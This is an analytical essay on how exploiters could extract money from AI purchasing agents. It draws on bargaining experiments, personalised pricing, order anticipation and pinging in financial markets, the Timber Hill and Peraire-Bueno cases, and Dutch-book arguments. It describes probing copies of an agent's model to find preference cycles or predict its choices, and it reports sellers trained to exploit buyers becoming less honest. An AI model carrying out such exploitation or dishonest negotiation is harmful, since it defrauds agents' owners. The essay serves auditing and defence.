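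Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that strong models can use a counterparty's limit if they know it for certain. They compared each model's earnings with those of a near-optimal program. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap when given the exact probabilities of the counterparty's possible limits, urgency and attitude, but closed it completely when given the true values. The simulated counterparties followed fixed rules, which may make them easier to exploit than another language model. Even so, the results suggest that an exploiter with only a probable limit should calculate its offers with ordinary software, as in the camera table, rather than leave them to a model.

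Training can also teach a model to use its knowledge of a buyer's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a seller that knew this limit and rewarded it for its share of the gain. One training method pushed the average price above the limit, so the untrained buyer did worse on average than if it had not traded. The trained sellers also became less honest.

A seller who pushes too hard may lose the sale. If the agent accepts $100 only 85% of the time, the camera seller earns $34 on average by asking for it, and would earn more by asking for $95 if the agent always accepts that. When the script in one of Liu's tests learned the limit at the start and held out for it, two models reached 11 and 18 percentage points fewer deals. Erdogan and colleagues found a similar effect in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. When Claude Opus 5.5 agents knew everyone's exact values,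 sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and the group achieved only 64% of the possible gains, compared with 95% when they knew only how the buyers and the sellers ranked.

### Personalised prices

Personalised pricing means charging each customer according to what that customer will pay. Sellers were estimating what customers would pay long before AI agents existed. Alavi and Nozari cite a 2020 study by Shiller, which found that browsing history alone predicted people's reservation prices well, and a 2023 study by Dubé and Misra, which found that personalised prices raised sellers' profits substantially and had mixed effects on customers.

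Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, argues that the effects of price discrimination depend on why customers are willing to pay. Basing prices on customers' true preferences harms them but makes the market more efficient, while basing prices on their mistakes harms them more and may make the market less efficient.

Suppose three buyers will pay up to $100, $90 and $70 for a camera that costs the seller $60. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, the most profitable price is $90. Two buyers purchase the camera, the seller earns $60, and the first buyer gains $10. If the seller instead charges each buyer the most they will pay, all three buy, the seller earns $80, and the buyers gain nothing. The total gain rises from $70 to $80 because the third buyer also gets a camera.

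But suppose the third buyer overestimates how often they would use the camera, and it is really worth only $50 to them. They lose $20 by paying $70, while the seller makes only $10 on the sale. The total gain is now $60, less than with a single price.

Bar-Gill's distinction between preferences and mistakes is useful for AI agents because a copy shares the live agent's mistakes but contains no information about the owner's preferences. GPT-4o would recommend headphones at a 22% higher price when a fact about returns was worded more flatteringly, and anyone with a copy could discover that. Copies are therefore suited to personalised pricing that exploits mistakes, which Bar-Gill considers the more harmful kind.

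An agent without such mistakes may still fail to protect some customers. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an agent that always chooses the product truly best for its user at current prices. Sellers change their prices in response, and in one case both products on a shopping platform become more expensive, so people who keep buying them pay more than they did without the agent.

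### Whether valuations matter more than incoherence

An agent's valuations are probably worth more to an exploiter than its inconsistencies. Taking the whole gain from one camera sale earns $40, and exploiting the preference cycle takes seven rounds to earn more than that. Every agent that buys things has a limit on what it will pay, and making the agent more coherent doesn't hide that limit. Clear preference cycles, by contrast, seem to be rare in simple choices, and the most coherent model's odds allowed an average guaranteed profit of only 0.2 cents per dollar staked.

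But the $6 lost to the cycle leaves the owner poorer than if the agent had done nothing, while the $40 lost to the informed seller means only that they missed a better deal. An auditor who reads that an agent "lost $40" to such a seller should ask what it would have paid if the seller hadn't known its limit. If the seller would have settled for $80, that knowledge cost the buyer $20, not $40.

The seller also needs something the agent wants and can't easily get elsewhere. If another shop has the same camera for $75, an agent that compares prices won't pay more than that, and the seller can earn at most $15 even if it knows the agent's limit. A bookie needs only enough money to pay out on the tickets it sells.

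A limit also applies to only one owner and often to one purchase, so the exploiter has to estimate it again each time. But every agent on the same model may share a cycle or a mistaken belief. If the owners' instructions didn't remove the cycle, a single search costing about $50 would let the exploiter take $6 once from each of 1,000 agents, or $6,000 in total. Estimating 1,000 limits would take 1,000 negotiations, even if the exploiter could reuse its simulations.

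## How traders have probed trading algorithms

Traders were studying each other's algorithms long before AI agents existed. A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to buy or sell, how much, and at what price. Its owner normally keeps the code secret, so other traders usually have no copy to query and have to watch what it does in the market or trade with it.

### How a large order gives itself away

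If a pension fund reveals that it wants to buy a million shares, sellers will raise their prices before it has bought many. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes this problem in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). Brokers on exchange floors used to deal with it by trading in small pieces without revealing the total. Now an algorithm usually splits the "parent" order into many "child" orders. Some go to dark pools, which are trading venues that don't display orders to the public.

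Order anticipation means inferring from such traces that a large order exists and trading ahead of it. It differs from front running in the strict sense, in which a broker breaches a duty to a client by trading ahead of their order. An order anticipator has no such duty to the fund and uses only information that anyone could observe.

Trading algorithms are easiest to spot when they trade in regular sizes at regular times, such as buying 500 shares at the start of every minute. Human traders leave patterns too. Castaldo (2012), in *The Mouse Traders vs. the HFT Cats*, quotes research on E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Round sizes such as 10, 50 and 100 contracts were much more common than neighboring sizes, probably because people were clicking buttons on a screen.

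Even when the child orders follow no regular pattern, they all go in the same direction. An anticipator can count how many trades a buyer started, by accepting a seller's price, and how many a seller started. If the fund is buying and starts one trade in five, and the other trades are evenly split, buyers will start 60% of all trades.

Suppose the anticipator first puts the chance of a large buyer at 10%. If buyers start 60 of the next 100 trades, that result is 7.5 times as likely with a large buyer as without one, so its estimate rises to 45%. After 200 trades, 120 of them started by buyers, its estimate rises to 86%. If the anticipator gains 5 cents a share when right and loses 5 cents when wrong, buying after 100 trades loses half a cent a share on average, but buying after 200 makes 3.6 cents.

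Some algorithms follow rules so simple that another trader who knew them could predict the next order. On May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, a large trader was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official US report on the crash, the algorithm's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next would be 1,800. Anyone who knew the rule could also have made the algorithm sell faster by trading more.

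### Pinging

A trader can find an order that hasn't traded yet by sending a ping, a small order that either trades immediately or is canceled. Watching alone wouldn't reveal the order. If a ping to buy 100 shares at $20.01 succeeds in a dark pool, someone there is willing to sell at that price. If ten more pings succeed, the seller probably has a large order.

The SEC distinguishes between pinging in an ordinary search for someone to trade with and pinging to find a large order and trade ahead of it, though the orders can look identical. Scopino (2015) lists other names for such practices in futures markets, including "HFT front running" and "abusive liquidity detection." HFT stands for high-frequency trading, in which firms use very fast computers to trade many times a day. A 2016 European Union regulation lists "ping orders" among the practices that can indicate market manipulation.

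The SEC's release also describes a trick that exploits a dark pool's pricing rule instead of its hidden orders. Many dark pools take their prices from public exchanges. Suppose buyers on the exchanges are offering at most $20.00 for a share, sellers are asking at least $20.10, and a dark pool trades at the midpoint, $20.05. A trader who wants to sell 5,000 shares there can first place a small public order to buy at $20.08. This raises the midpoint to $20.09, so the trader sells the shares in the dark pool for $200 more than at the original midpoint, then cancels the public order.

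### Small losses that buy information

Clark-Joseph (2012), in *Exploratory Trading*, looked for evidence that traders place money-losing orders to gain information. His data covered every order in the E-mini market over about six weeks in late 2010 and showed which orders came from the same account. Of the 30 high-frequency traders he identified, eight made money overall on aggressive orders, which trade immediately at a price someone else has offered. All eight consistently lost money on their smallest aggressive orders and more than made up for it on larger ones.

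He explains the small orders as tests of how the market will react. Suppose a trader expects a burst of buying but doesn't know whether sellers will absorb it without raising their prices. Buying 100 contracts first earns $500 if they raise prices and loses $600 if they don't. If the two cases are equally likely, buying without knowing which applies loses $50 on average. But if a one-contract order costs $5 and shows which case applies, the trader can buy the 100 contracts only when prices will rise, and earns $245 on average after the cost of the test.

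Clark-Joseph tested this explanation against the traders' later orders. The market's reaction to a trader's own small order helped predict the profit on that trader's next order, in a way that the reaction to other traders' small orders did not. He couldn't tell from the records what the traders intended, but he also ruled out a simpler explanation, that they were just adjusting how many contracts they held.

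Researchers disagree about how much large investors lose to traders like these. Hirschey (2021), in *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?*, found that high-frequency traders' aggressive orders tended to come before other investors' trades in the same direction. But Brogaard, Hendershott and colleagues (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and the Execution Costs of Institutional Investors*, found that after upgrades made the London Stock Exchange faster, high-frequency trading increased while institutions' trading costs stayed the same.

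*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2019) may explain part of the disagreement. It found that high-frequency traders at first took the other side of large split orders, which makes those orders cheaper to complete. They later switched to trading in the same direction, mostly when the institution was well informed about the share. Traders need time to recognise a large order, so a fund that finishes early may benefit from the same traders who would have exploited it later.

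### The Timber Hill case

Timber Hill, part of the US broker Interactive Brokers, used an algorithm to quote buying and selling prices for shares on the Oslo stock exchange. In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, independently worked out how the algorithm reacted to trades. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a newspaper, according to Information Age.

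According to TradeWinds, the algorithm's weakness was that it didn't distinguish between large and small trades. The table uses invented prices in kroner to show how a trader could exploit this. The algorithm initially offers to buy at 99.80 and sell at 100.20, and moves both prices by 0.20 after each trade, whatever its size.

| Trader's action | Price | Algorithm's new prices (buying / selling) |
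|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 shares | 100.20 | 100.00 / 100.40 |
| Buys 100 | 100.40 | 100.20 / 100.60 |
| Buys 100 | 100.60 | 100.40 / 100.80 |
| Buys 100 | 100.80 | 100.60 / 101.00 |
| Buys 100 | 101.00 | 100.80 / 101.20 |
| Sells all 1,400 | 100.80 | 100.60 / 101.00 |

The trader pays 140,480 kroner and receives 141,120, for a profit of 640. Without the four small purchases, the trader would have sold the first 1,000 shares at 100.00 and lost 200. The algorithm's owner ends with the same number of shares and 640 kroner less, so this is a money pump. It works without a preference cycle among different goods because each trade changes the price of the next one.

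The trades were easy to see. *Robotsaken* ("the robot case"; Kjøde, 2010), a presentation from Norway's financial regulator, describes how the exchange noticed unusual price swings in three shares. The exchange examined well over 100 cases and reported them to the regulator. Only three of its member firms had taken part in all the cases, and they usually accounted for 80% to 90% of the trading.

In June 2010, prosecutors charged the two men with market manipulation. The Supreme Court's judgment, published by Norges domstoler (the Norwegian courts), records 42 counts against one of them. The first court convicted both. According to TradeWinds, they had made about $50,000, and the court confiscated their profit, fined them, and gave them suspended jail sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeal court then acquitted them, the prosecutors appealed, and the Supreme Court cleared them in 2012, as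 Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reports.

In *Robotsaken*, a public prosecutor's presentation with the same title, Knudsen (2012) explains that all five Supreme Court judges thought the men had manipulated the market in principle. The trades sent a misleading signal because they didn't reflect real supply and demand, and even a very brief distortion of the price counted. But three of the five voted to acquit under a general doctrine of Norwegian criminal law that lets a court acquit someone whose conduct fits the wording of an offence but isn't wrongful enough to punish. The other two disagreed. Knudsen adds that a regulator might still be able to confiscate the profit in a similar case.

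### Testing trades on a copy of the ledger

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that a network of computers updates by adding a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Many transactions wait in a public queue before they enter a block, so bots can read them and place their own trades before or after them. A sandwich bot buys a token just before someone else's purchase, then sells it after that purchase pushes the price higher.

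A bot's owner can test a transaction on a copy of Ethereum's ledger before sending it. Anyone can keep a current copy. The programs that run Ethereum's automated exchanges are public, and they always produce the same result from the same starting point. The bot loads the latest balances, runs the planned transactions in order, records the profit and discards the copy. It can try thousands of purchase sizes this way without spending tokens or revealing anything to other traders.

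In a simple example, an exchange holds a pool of dollars and tokens and charges no fees. Its program sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. A customer is about to spend $1,000 on tokens.

| Simulated step | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bot spends $1,000 and gets 909 tokens | 11,000 | 9,091 |
| Customer spends $1,000 and gets 758 tokens | 12,000 | 8,333 |
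| Bot sells its 909 tokens for $1,180 | 10,820 | 9,242 |

The bot will earn the simulated profit of $180 if the live block contains the same steps in the same order. But if someone replaces the customer's purchase with a sale of 100,000 tokens, the bot's 909 tokens will fetch less than $8. To prevent this, bot owners send their transactions in bundles that are supposed to run in a fixed order or not at all.

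A program's author can also set a trap for anyone who simulates it. The program can check for signs of a simulation, such as a placeholder instead of the block producer's address, and pay out only when it finds them.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25 million from three traders' bots by replacing the transactions the bots were relying on. CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024) summarises the indictment, in which prosecutors described months of preparation. The brothers sent bait transactions to find out how the bots traded, and set up 16 validators, the computers that add new blocks to the ledger.

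When one of the brothers' validators was due to add a block, the brothers sent eight more bait transactions, and the bots built bundles around them. As Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, specialised firms assemble blocks, and a service called a relay keeps the contents secret until a validator has signed a summary of the block. The brothers' validator signed a summary with two important fields set to zero, and the relay released the contents without checking those fields.

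The brothers could then build a different block. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens, which were hard to sell anywhere else. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

The brothers learned what bait to use by studying the bots, but to make the money they also needed the flaw in the relay, because the bundles would otherwise have protected the bots. The bots' owners may have simulated their trades perfectly and still lost, since the live block contained different transactions.

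The first jury couldn't agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025. On November 16, 2026, she acquitted the brothers of all charges and closed the case. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it, and the false fields hadn't affected the relay, which never checked them. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, the defence had also argued that by sending the bait transactions, the brothers made no promise about the order of transactions in the block.

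Clarke described Ethereum as an adversarial environment with no terms of use. Toon (2026) notes in *Code is Law* that she compared the case to Avraham Eisenberg's, in which a judge had overturned a conviction over a 2022 crypto exploit for similar reasons. But she decided only whether the evidence could support these charges, not whether the brothers had broken other laws. Someone who used the same kind of bait on a regulated exchange, or against an AI agent whose provider has terms of use, couldn't rely on her ruling.

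### Live probes compared with queries to a copy

| | Probing a live trading algorithm | Querying a copy of an AI agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Losses and fees on real trades | A small fee for each query |
| Effect on prices | Each probe can move them | None |
| Who can see it | Other traders, the exchange and the target's owner | The model's provider, or nobody if the exploiter has the weights |
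| What it reveals | How the target behaves now, including traces of its current orders | How the model tends to behave |
| What the exploiter has to learn | Often one narrow rule | Many prices and choices, which depend on wording and instructions |

If every probe of a live algorithm lost $5, 960 probes would cost $4,800. The same number of queries to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $50 and be enough to find, price and confirm a preference cycle among 100 options. The live probes would also alert the target's owner, who could change the algorithm before the search was finished. Even Larsen and Veiby, who needed far less information, left a pattern that the exchange could trace.

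Live probes measure the target itself, so the trader doesn't have to worry about whether results from a copy apply to it. They can also find information that no copy contains. For example, a successful ping reveals that somebody wants to sell now, whereas a copy of an AI agent's model can't show whether the agent's owner has just told it to sell a million shares.

Trading algorithms are usually easier to learn than language models, too. Traders mainly had to discover how far the price moved after a trade with Timber Hill's algorithm, and a few trades were enough. The wording of an order presumably had no effect, because an exchange accepts orders only in a fixed format. A language model's price for the same bet can change with an irrelevant remark or a different system prompt. Someone who sends hundreds of queries to a copy may therefore learn less about a live agent than traders learned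 about Timber Hill's algorithm from a handful of trades.

An exploiter can combine offline simulation with live testing, as Ethereum traders do. Traders can simulate an exchange's public program on a copy of the ledger. Other people's bots run on private code, so the Peraire-Buenos had to study those with real transactions. An exploiter could similarly use copies of an agent to find the few live offers that would reveal the most about its private instructions, and make only those.

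### What the markets' defences achieved

Traders who split large orders often randomise the size and timing of the pieces. An algorithm that buys between 200 and 800 shares at irregular intervals is harder to recognise than one that buys 500 every minute. Hirschey's results suggest that disguise helps, because high-frequency traders anticipated other investors' trades better when those investors seemed to be trying less hard to hide them.

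Randomising doesn't hide the direction of the order, though, and the anticipator who counted trades started by buyers didn't use their size or timing. Against that method, the fund has to trade more slowly. If it makes one trade in ten instead of one in five, buyers will start 55% of trades instead of 60%, and the anticipator will need about 800 trades instead of 200 to become equally confident. By then the fund will have made 80 purchases instead of 40. But 800 trades take four times as long as 200, and the price may have risen for other reasons in the meantime.

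The fund can make pings less effective by setting a minimum trade size. If it tells a dark pool not to fill its order in pieces smaller than 5,000 shares, a ping for 100 shares won't detect the order. At $20 a share, a trader would have to risk trading $100,000 of shares to detect it, instead of $2,000. But the fund also misses genuine sellers with fewer than 5,000 shares, and a trader whose ping is large enough learns more, because a successful trade shows that the other side wanted at least 5,000.

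In 2010 the SEC was still asking whether all dark pools had tools against such gaming and how well the tools worked. A firm like Timber Hill, which quotes prices to everyone, can counter it more directly by making its prices move less after small trades. Four purchases of 100 shares would then no longer raise the price as much as four purchases of 1,000.

The EU's later market abuse rules also cover some of these tactics. The rules, which the Norwegian regulator Finanstilsynet quotes in its decision *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, treat certain algorithmic orders as manipulation. These include orders that mislead other traders about supply, demand or price and make genuine orders harder to identify. Regulators can therefore punish disruptive probing, but only after someone notices it.

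Minimum trade sizes would do little to protect an AI agent whose model an exploiter can query elsewhere. They make small live probes useless, but an exploiter who has already tested a trade on copies can start with a large one. Randomising the agent's prices would be a bigger obstacle, as it is in bargaining, because an exploiter can't learn from copies which price the live agent will quote next.

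## Whether a bookie with a copy knows too much

Suppose an agent has a betting quotient of 0.5 for each of the two horses in a race. A bookie who has just heard that the first horse won can buy a ticket on it from the agent for 50 cents and collect $1. The profit is certain, but it doesn't reveal a fault in the agent's prices, which were reasonable for someone who hadn't heard the result. If the quotients had been 0.6 and 0.5, the prices would have been faulty, because a bookie who knew nothing about the race could have sold the agent both tickets and kept 10 cents whichever horse won.

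Even a fully rational agent can lose to someone better informed, so a loss is evidence of irrationality only if ignorance doesn't explain it. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, therefore requires that the exploiter know no more than the agent does. The bookie needs to know the agent's probabilities to make a Dutch book, so under this requirement the agent must know them too, which Rabinowicz admits is not trivial. Gustafsson adds in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the exploiter must not rely on knowledge about the future that the agent lacks.

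A copy seems to break this condition. An exploiter who has tested a money pump on copies may know that the live agent has a 95% chance of accepting the third swap. When the live agent considers the first swap, it may not know that there will be a third, let alone how it will respond. By this argument, losing to such an exploiter is no more evidence about the agent's rationality than losing to the bookie who had heard the result.

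But the argument counts everything the exploiter knows, when only the knowledge the trades depend on matters. Someone could query a copy 7,000 times and then make a Dutch book using only two prices that the live agent has just quoted.

### Prices held at one time

A Dutch book against the odds an agent holds at one time requires only those odds and some arithmetic. An agent that quotes 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain already has both numbers. The copy helps the exploiter find which tickets to ask about, but the agent could find the conflict by asking itself the same questions.

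Rabinowicz argues that an agent that is good at logic and arithmetic, and prefers more money to less, can be exploited only if it decides on the offers separately. If it considered the two tickets together, it would see that they cost $1.10 in total and always pay $1. He concludes that Dutch books give you a reason to keep your odds consistent only if you decide on bets one at a time.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that ignoring an available option, such as refusing the whole package, is itself irrational. If so, the fault would lie in how the agent makes decisions, and there might be nothing wrong with its odds. Rabinowicz replied that nobody considers every available option, and that an agent choosing between accepting and refusing a single bet has considered enough.

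He thinks a person would have to put on artificial blinkers to decide separately on bets offered at the same time. An AI agent's software can impose such blinkers by opening a new session for each request. Models' odds tend to be more consistent when they price related bets in one session, so an owner whose agent loses money this way may be able to fix the problem by changing how the software groups requests, without changing the model.

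### Trades spread over time

A Dutch book can also combine bets made at different times, and then the exploiter needs to know how the agent will respond later. Rabinowicz gives an example that he credits to David Christensen. In a version about the weather, an agent suspects that by tomorrow it will be underestimating the chance of rain on Saturday, perhaps because its owner plans to move it to a cheaper model overnight. It thinks there is a 20% chance that tomorrow's estimate will be 50% or lower, and that if so, rain will really be 75% likely. The bookie sells it two bets today:

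- for $1, a bet that pays $5 if tomorrow's estimate is 50% or lower
- for $15, a bet that pays $20 if it rains on Saturday, with a refund if tomorrow's estimate is above 50%

Both prices are fair by the agent's own odds. If tomorrow's estimate is above 50%, the agent loses $1 on the first bet and gets a refund on the second. If the estimate is 50% or lower, the agent makes $4 on the first bet. The bookie then offers $10 for the second bet. The agent now considers that price fair or generous, so it sells and loses $5. Either way, the agent ends up $1 poorer.

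If the agent refused that last offer, the bookie would be left with a gamble, gaining $11 if Saturday is dry and losing $9 if it rains. By querying a copy, the bookie could learn in advance whether the agent is likely to accept. But the agent can work this out too, since it knows that anyone who thinks rain is at most 50% likely should be willing to sell a $20 ticket for $10.

Even when the bookie and the agent have the same knowledge, this loss may not reveal a fault in the agent. Rabinowicz notes that an agent can have good reasons to expect its judgment to get worse. The agent in the example may be right about the cheaper model.

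An agent that knows the whole plan might refuse today's bets, so that the bookie has nothing to buy back tomorrow. Rabinowicz reports a reply by Brian Skyrms. The bookie adds a small payment to each bet, and will make tomorrow's offer whatever the agent does today. If the payment is 10 cents, accepting today's two bets makes the agent 20 cents better off by its own odds, regardless of what it does tomorrow. So it accepts them and loses 70 or 80 cents overall.

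### Agents that see the offers coming

The academic with three contracts could escape the dean's original money pump by looking ahead and refusing the second swap. Rabinowicz prevents this by making the dean persistent. The dean schedules exactly three meetings, and if the academic refuses a swap at one meeting, the dean offers it again at the next. The academic knows all this from the start.

| Swaps accepted | Final contract | Total paid |
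|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | $0 |
| 1 | C | $20 |
| 2 | B | $40 |
| 3 | A | $60 |

At the last meeting, the academic will accept whichever swap is on offer, because they prefer the new contract by more than $20. Refusing at the second meeting would therefore mean one fewer swap in total. They prefer the result of two swaps to the result of one, and the result of three to the result of two, so they accept. At the first meeting, they choose between ending with A after paying $60 and ending with B after paying $40, and they accept for the same reason. The academic foresees every step and still pays $60 to end up with the contract they already had.

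The argument here assumes that the academic would still trust their own later choices after making an irrational one, and Gustafsson calls this assumption contentious. His own version, in which the dean asks for a fee at the start, doesn't need it, and he extends that version so that the agent pays over $1,000,000. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) also avoids the assumption, with a version in which the dean pays the academic a little for each swap to a contract they like less. Three swaps would return the academic to contract A with three payments, but they refuse the first swap, which ends the offers. They miss a sure gain, but nobody else receives it, so an exploiter gains nothing from this version.

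All these versions assume that the agent knows every offer in advance. An AI agent in a marketplace may get offers one at a time from strangers, without knowing what comes next. The exploiter knows the schedule because it wrote it, and it can use copies to learn how the agent will probably answer each offer. A copy therefore widens the difference in knowledge that the simple money pump depends on. An agent that loses $6 to the simple pump may have lost it only because it didn't know which offers were coming.

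An auditor can test for this by giving a fresh copy the full schedule of offers and fees and a record of how other copies answered, then running the trades again. If the copy still pays, it isn't losing money because it didn't know the schedule. If it refuses, the auditor should also try the persistent offers and the fee at the start.

### When the opponent can predict the choice

An exploiter can also use a copy against an agent whose odds and preferences are consistent. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer to leave. Both sides know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

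Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. Refusing both boxes costs nothing. But under causal decision theory, a leading account of rational choice, an agent judges an action only by what it would cause, and buying a box today can't change what the seller did yesterday. At least one box must contain money, since the seller can't have expected the buyer to take both. The buyer's probabilities for the two boxes being full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one is 50% or more. That box seems to the buyer to be worth at least $1.50, so the buyer pays $1 for it.

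Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier offer that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

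Oesterheld and Conitzer answer the objection that the seller knows too much by pointing out that someone else can make the prediction and fill the boxes, so the seller need never look inside. She then knows no more about the contents than the buyer does. The buyer also knows the rules and how accurate the predictions are, which is enough to work out that buyers lose on average.

A copy could supply the predictions. They don't have to be very accurate, because the seller can adjust the prize. If the seller is right 60% of the time and puts $2.20 in a box instead of $3, the buyer still thinks one of the boxes is worth at least $1.10, and the seller makes 12 cents on average. If copies of an agent choose the first box in 60 of 100 sessions, and the live agent behaves the same way, the seller can reach that accuracy by always predicting the first box. Neither the linear program nor a search for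 preference cycles would reveal this weakness.

An agent can defend itself by choosing at random. If it picks a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, it finds the $3 half the time and makes 50 cents on average. But the seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the agent will toss a coin. Causal decision theory also doesn't require the toss, since it never rates tossing a coin above taking the better-looking box.

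Other replies change the theory or how the agent applies it. Schwarz's agent, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, has to use its probabilities at the moment of choice. As it leans towards one box, that box starts to look empty and the other better, so it can't settle on either. If the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes money on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents. If the predictor can, no choice is stable, though Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box.

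Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that, in similar cases, causal decision theory recommends the gamble only to risk-neutral agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an agent unsure which probabilities to use could judge each box by its worst plausible value, and so buy neither. An agent could also avoid the 20-cent fee by choosing a single plan for Monday and Tuesday together, but it would still buy a box if it faced only Tuesday's offer.

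The main rival, evidential decision theory, treats an agent's own choice as evidence. An agent that follows it won't buy a box, because choosing one is a sign that the box is probably empty. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a different opponent who can exploit such an agent. An AI investor sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher who has its source code can extract money from it with a carefully designed message.

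For example, suppose the researcher asks for $100 million, and sends the message only if exactly one of these is true: there is a scandal, or the investor will pay. Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so the investor pays $100 million to avoid learning that it has lost $150 million. An investor known to pay would get this message 99.6% of the time and lose about $100.2 million on average, including losses from the rare scandals, while one known to refuse would lose only $0.6 million. The researcher also has to know whether there is a scandal, so the exploiter knows more than the investor about the world as well as about the investor's own behavior.

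An opponent with the agent's code and full control of prices would be even harder to beat. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves that for any trading program, someone with its code can compute a sequence of prices that defeats it over every period. A different program might profit from those prices, but it would have a losing sequence of its own. Since every program has such an opponent, losing to one is not evidence of a particular fault. Oesterheld and Conitzer's case is more troubling because the buyer could keep its money by declining to buy, but chooses to buy anyway.

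### A standard that lets the bookie read the prices

The requirement of equal knowledge is hard to apply to mathematics. Suppose an agent will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A bookie who has calculated the digit is sure to profit, even though the agent has the same definition of π and only lacks the calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, consider the usual ban on Dutch books implausibly strong for this reason. A bookie can exploit an agent by knowing one logical fact that the agent doesn't, so an agent would have to know all of logic to be safe.

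They propose a weaker standard, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out in full in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day, a reasoner posts prices for mathematical claims, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders see all the prices so far, including that day's, then buy and sell as they like. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit, where "efficient" means that the trader's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

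For example, suppose a reasoner always prices the claim that 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, and a trader can buy one ticket a day. Once the proof appears, every ticket is worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor must eventually raise its price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one, and show that their prices become fully coherent in the limit.

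Garrabrant and colleagues place one restriction on how traders use prices: their orders must change gradually as prices change, so very small price differences barely affect their trades. Without this restriction, a trader could beat any price for the claim "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents" by switching from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. If the price is 49 cents, the claim is true and buyers profit. If it is 50 cents, the claim is false and sellers profit. A logical inductor's price for claims of this kind approaches 50 cents.

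Under this standard, if an efficient strategy can take unlimited money from an agent at limited risk, the agent has failed to learn something it could have learned, even if the strategy relies on reading the agent's prices. But a copy can give an exploiter more information than these traders have, because it might also show what the agent will charge tomorrow.

The standard is also lenient because it allows any finite loss. An agent that loses $6 to a money pump a thousand times can still meet it, but not one that would keep losing $6 a round indefinitely, as a live agent with no memory between sessions might. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical, and their guarantees apply only in the long run, so an auditor can't use logical induction as a pass-or-fail test.

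### What a loss says about the agent

To judge an agent by its losses, an auditor has to ask what each set of trades relied on.

| What the trades relied on | What the loss suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent's prices at one time | Its prices conflict, and it decided on the bets separately |
| Its answers to later offers | Conflicting preferences, if it still pays when it knows the whole schedule |
| A prediction of its choice | A possible fault in how it makes decisions, depending on which decision theory is right |
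| A fact about the world that it lacked | Nothing about its rationality |

Using a copy doesn't by itself move a loss from one row to another. If an agent's prices add up to 1.1, they did so before anyone queried a copy, and the copy only let the exploiter find out sooner. The same is true of a preference cycle. An auditor who has confirmed a cycle on copies given the live agent's instructions has direct evidence of the inconsistency and doesn't need to wait for anyone to lose money.

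However, the owner loses real money in every row. If an agent loses only because its opponent can predict its choices, it may have no inconsistency to repair. Its owner may do better to make those choices harder to predict or to limit which offers the agent can accept.
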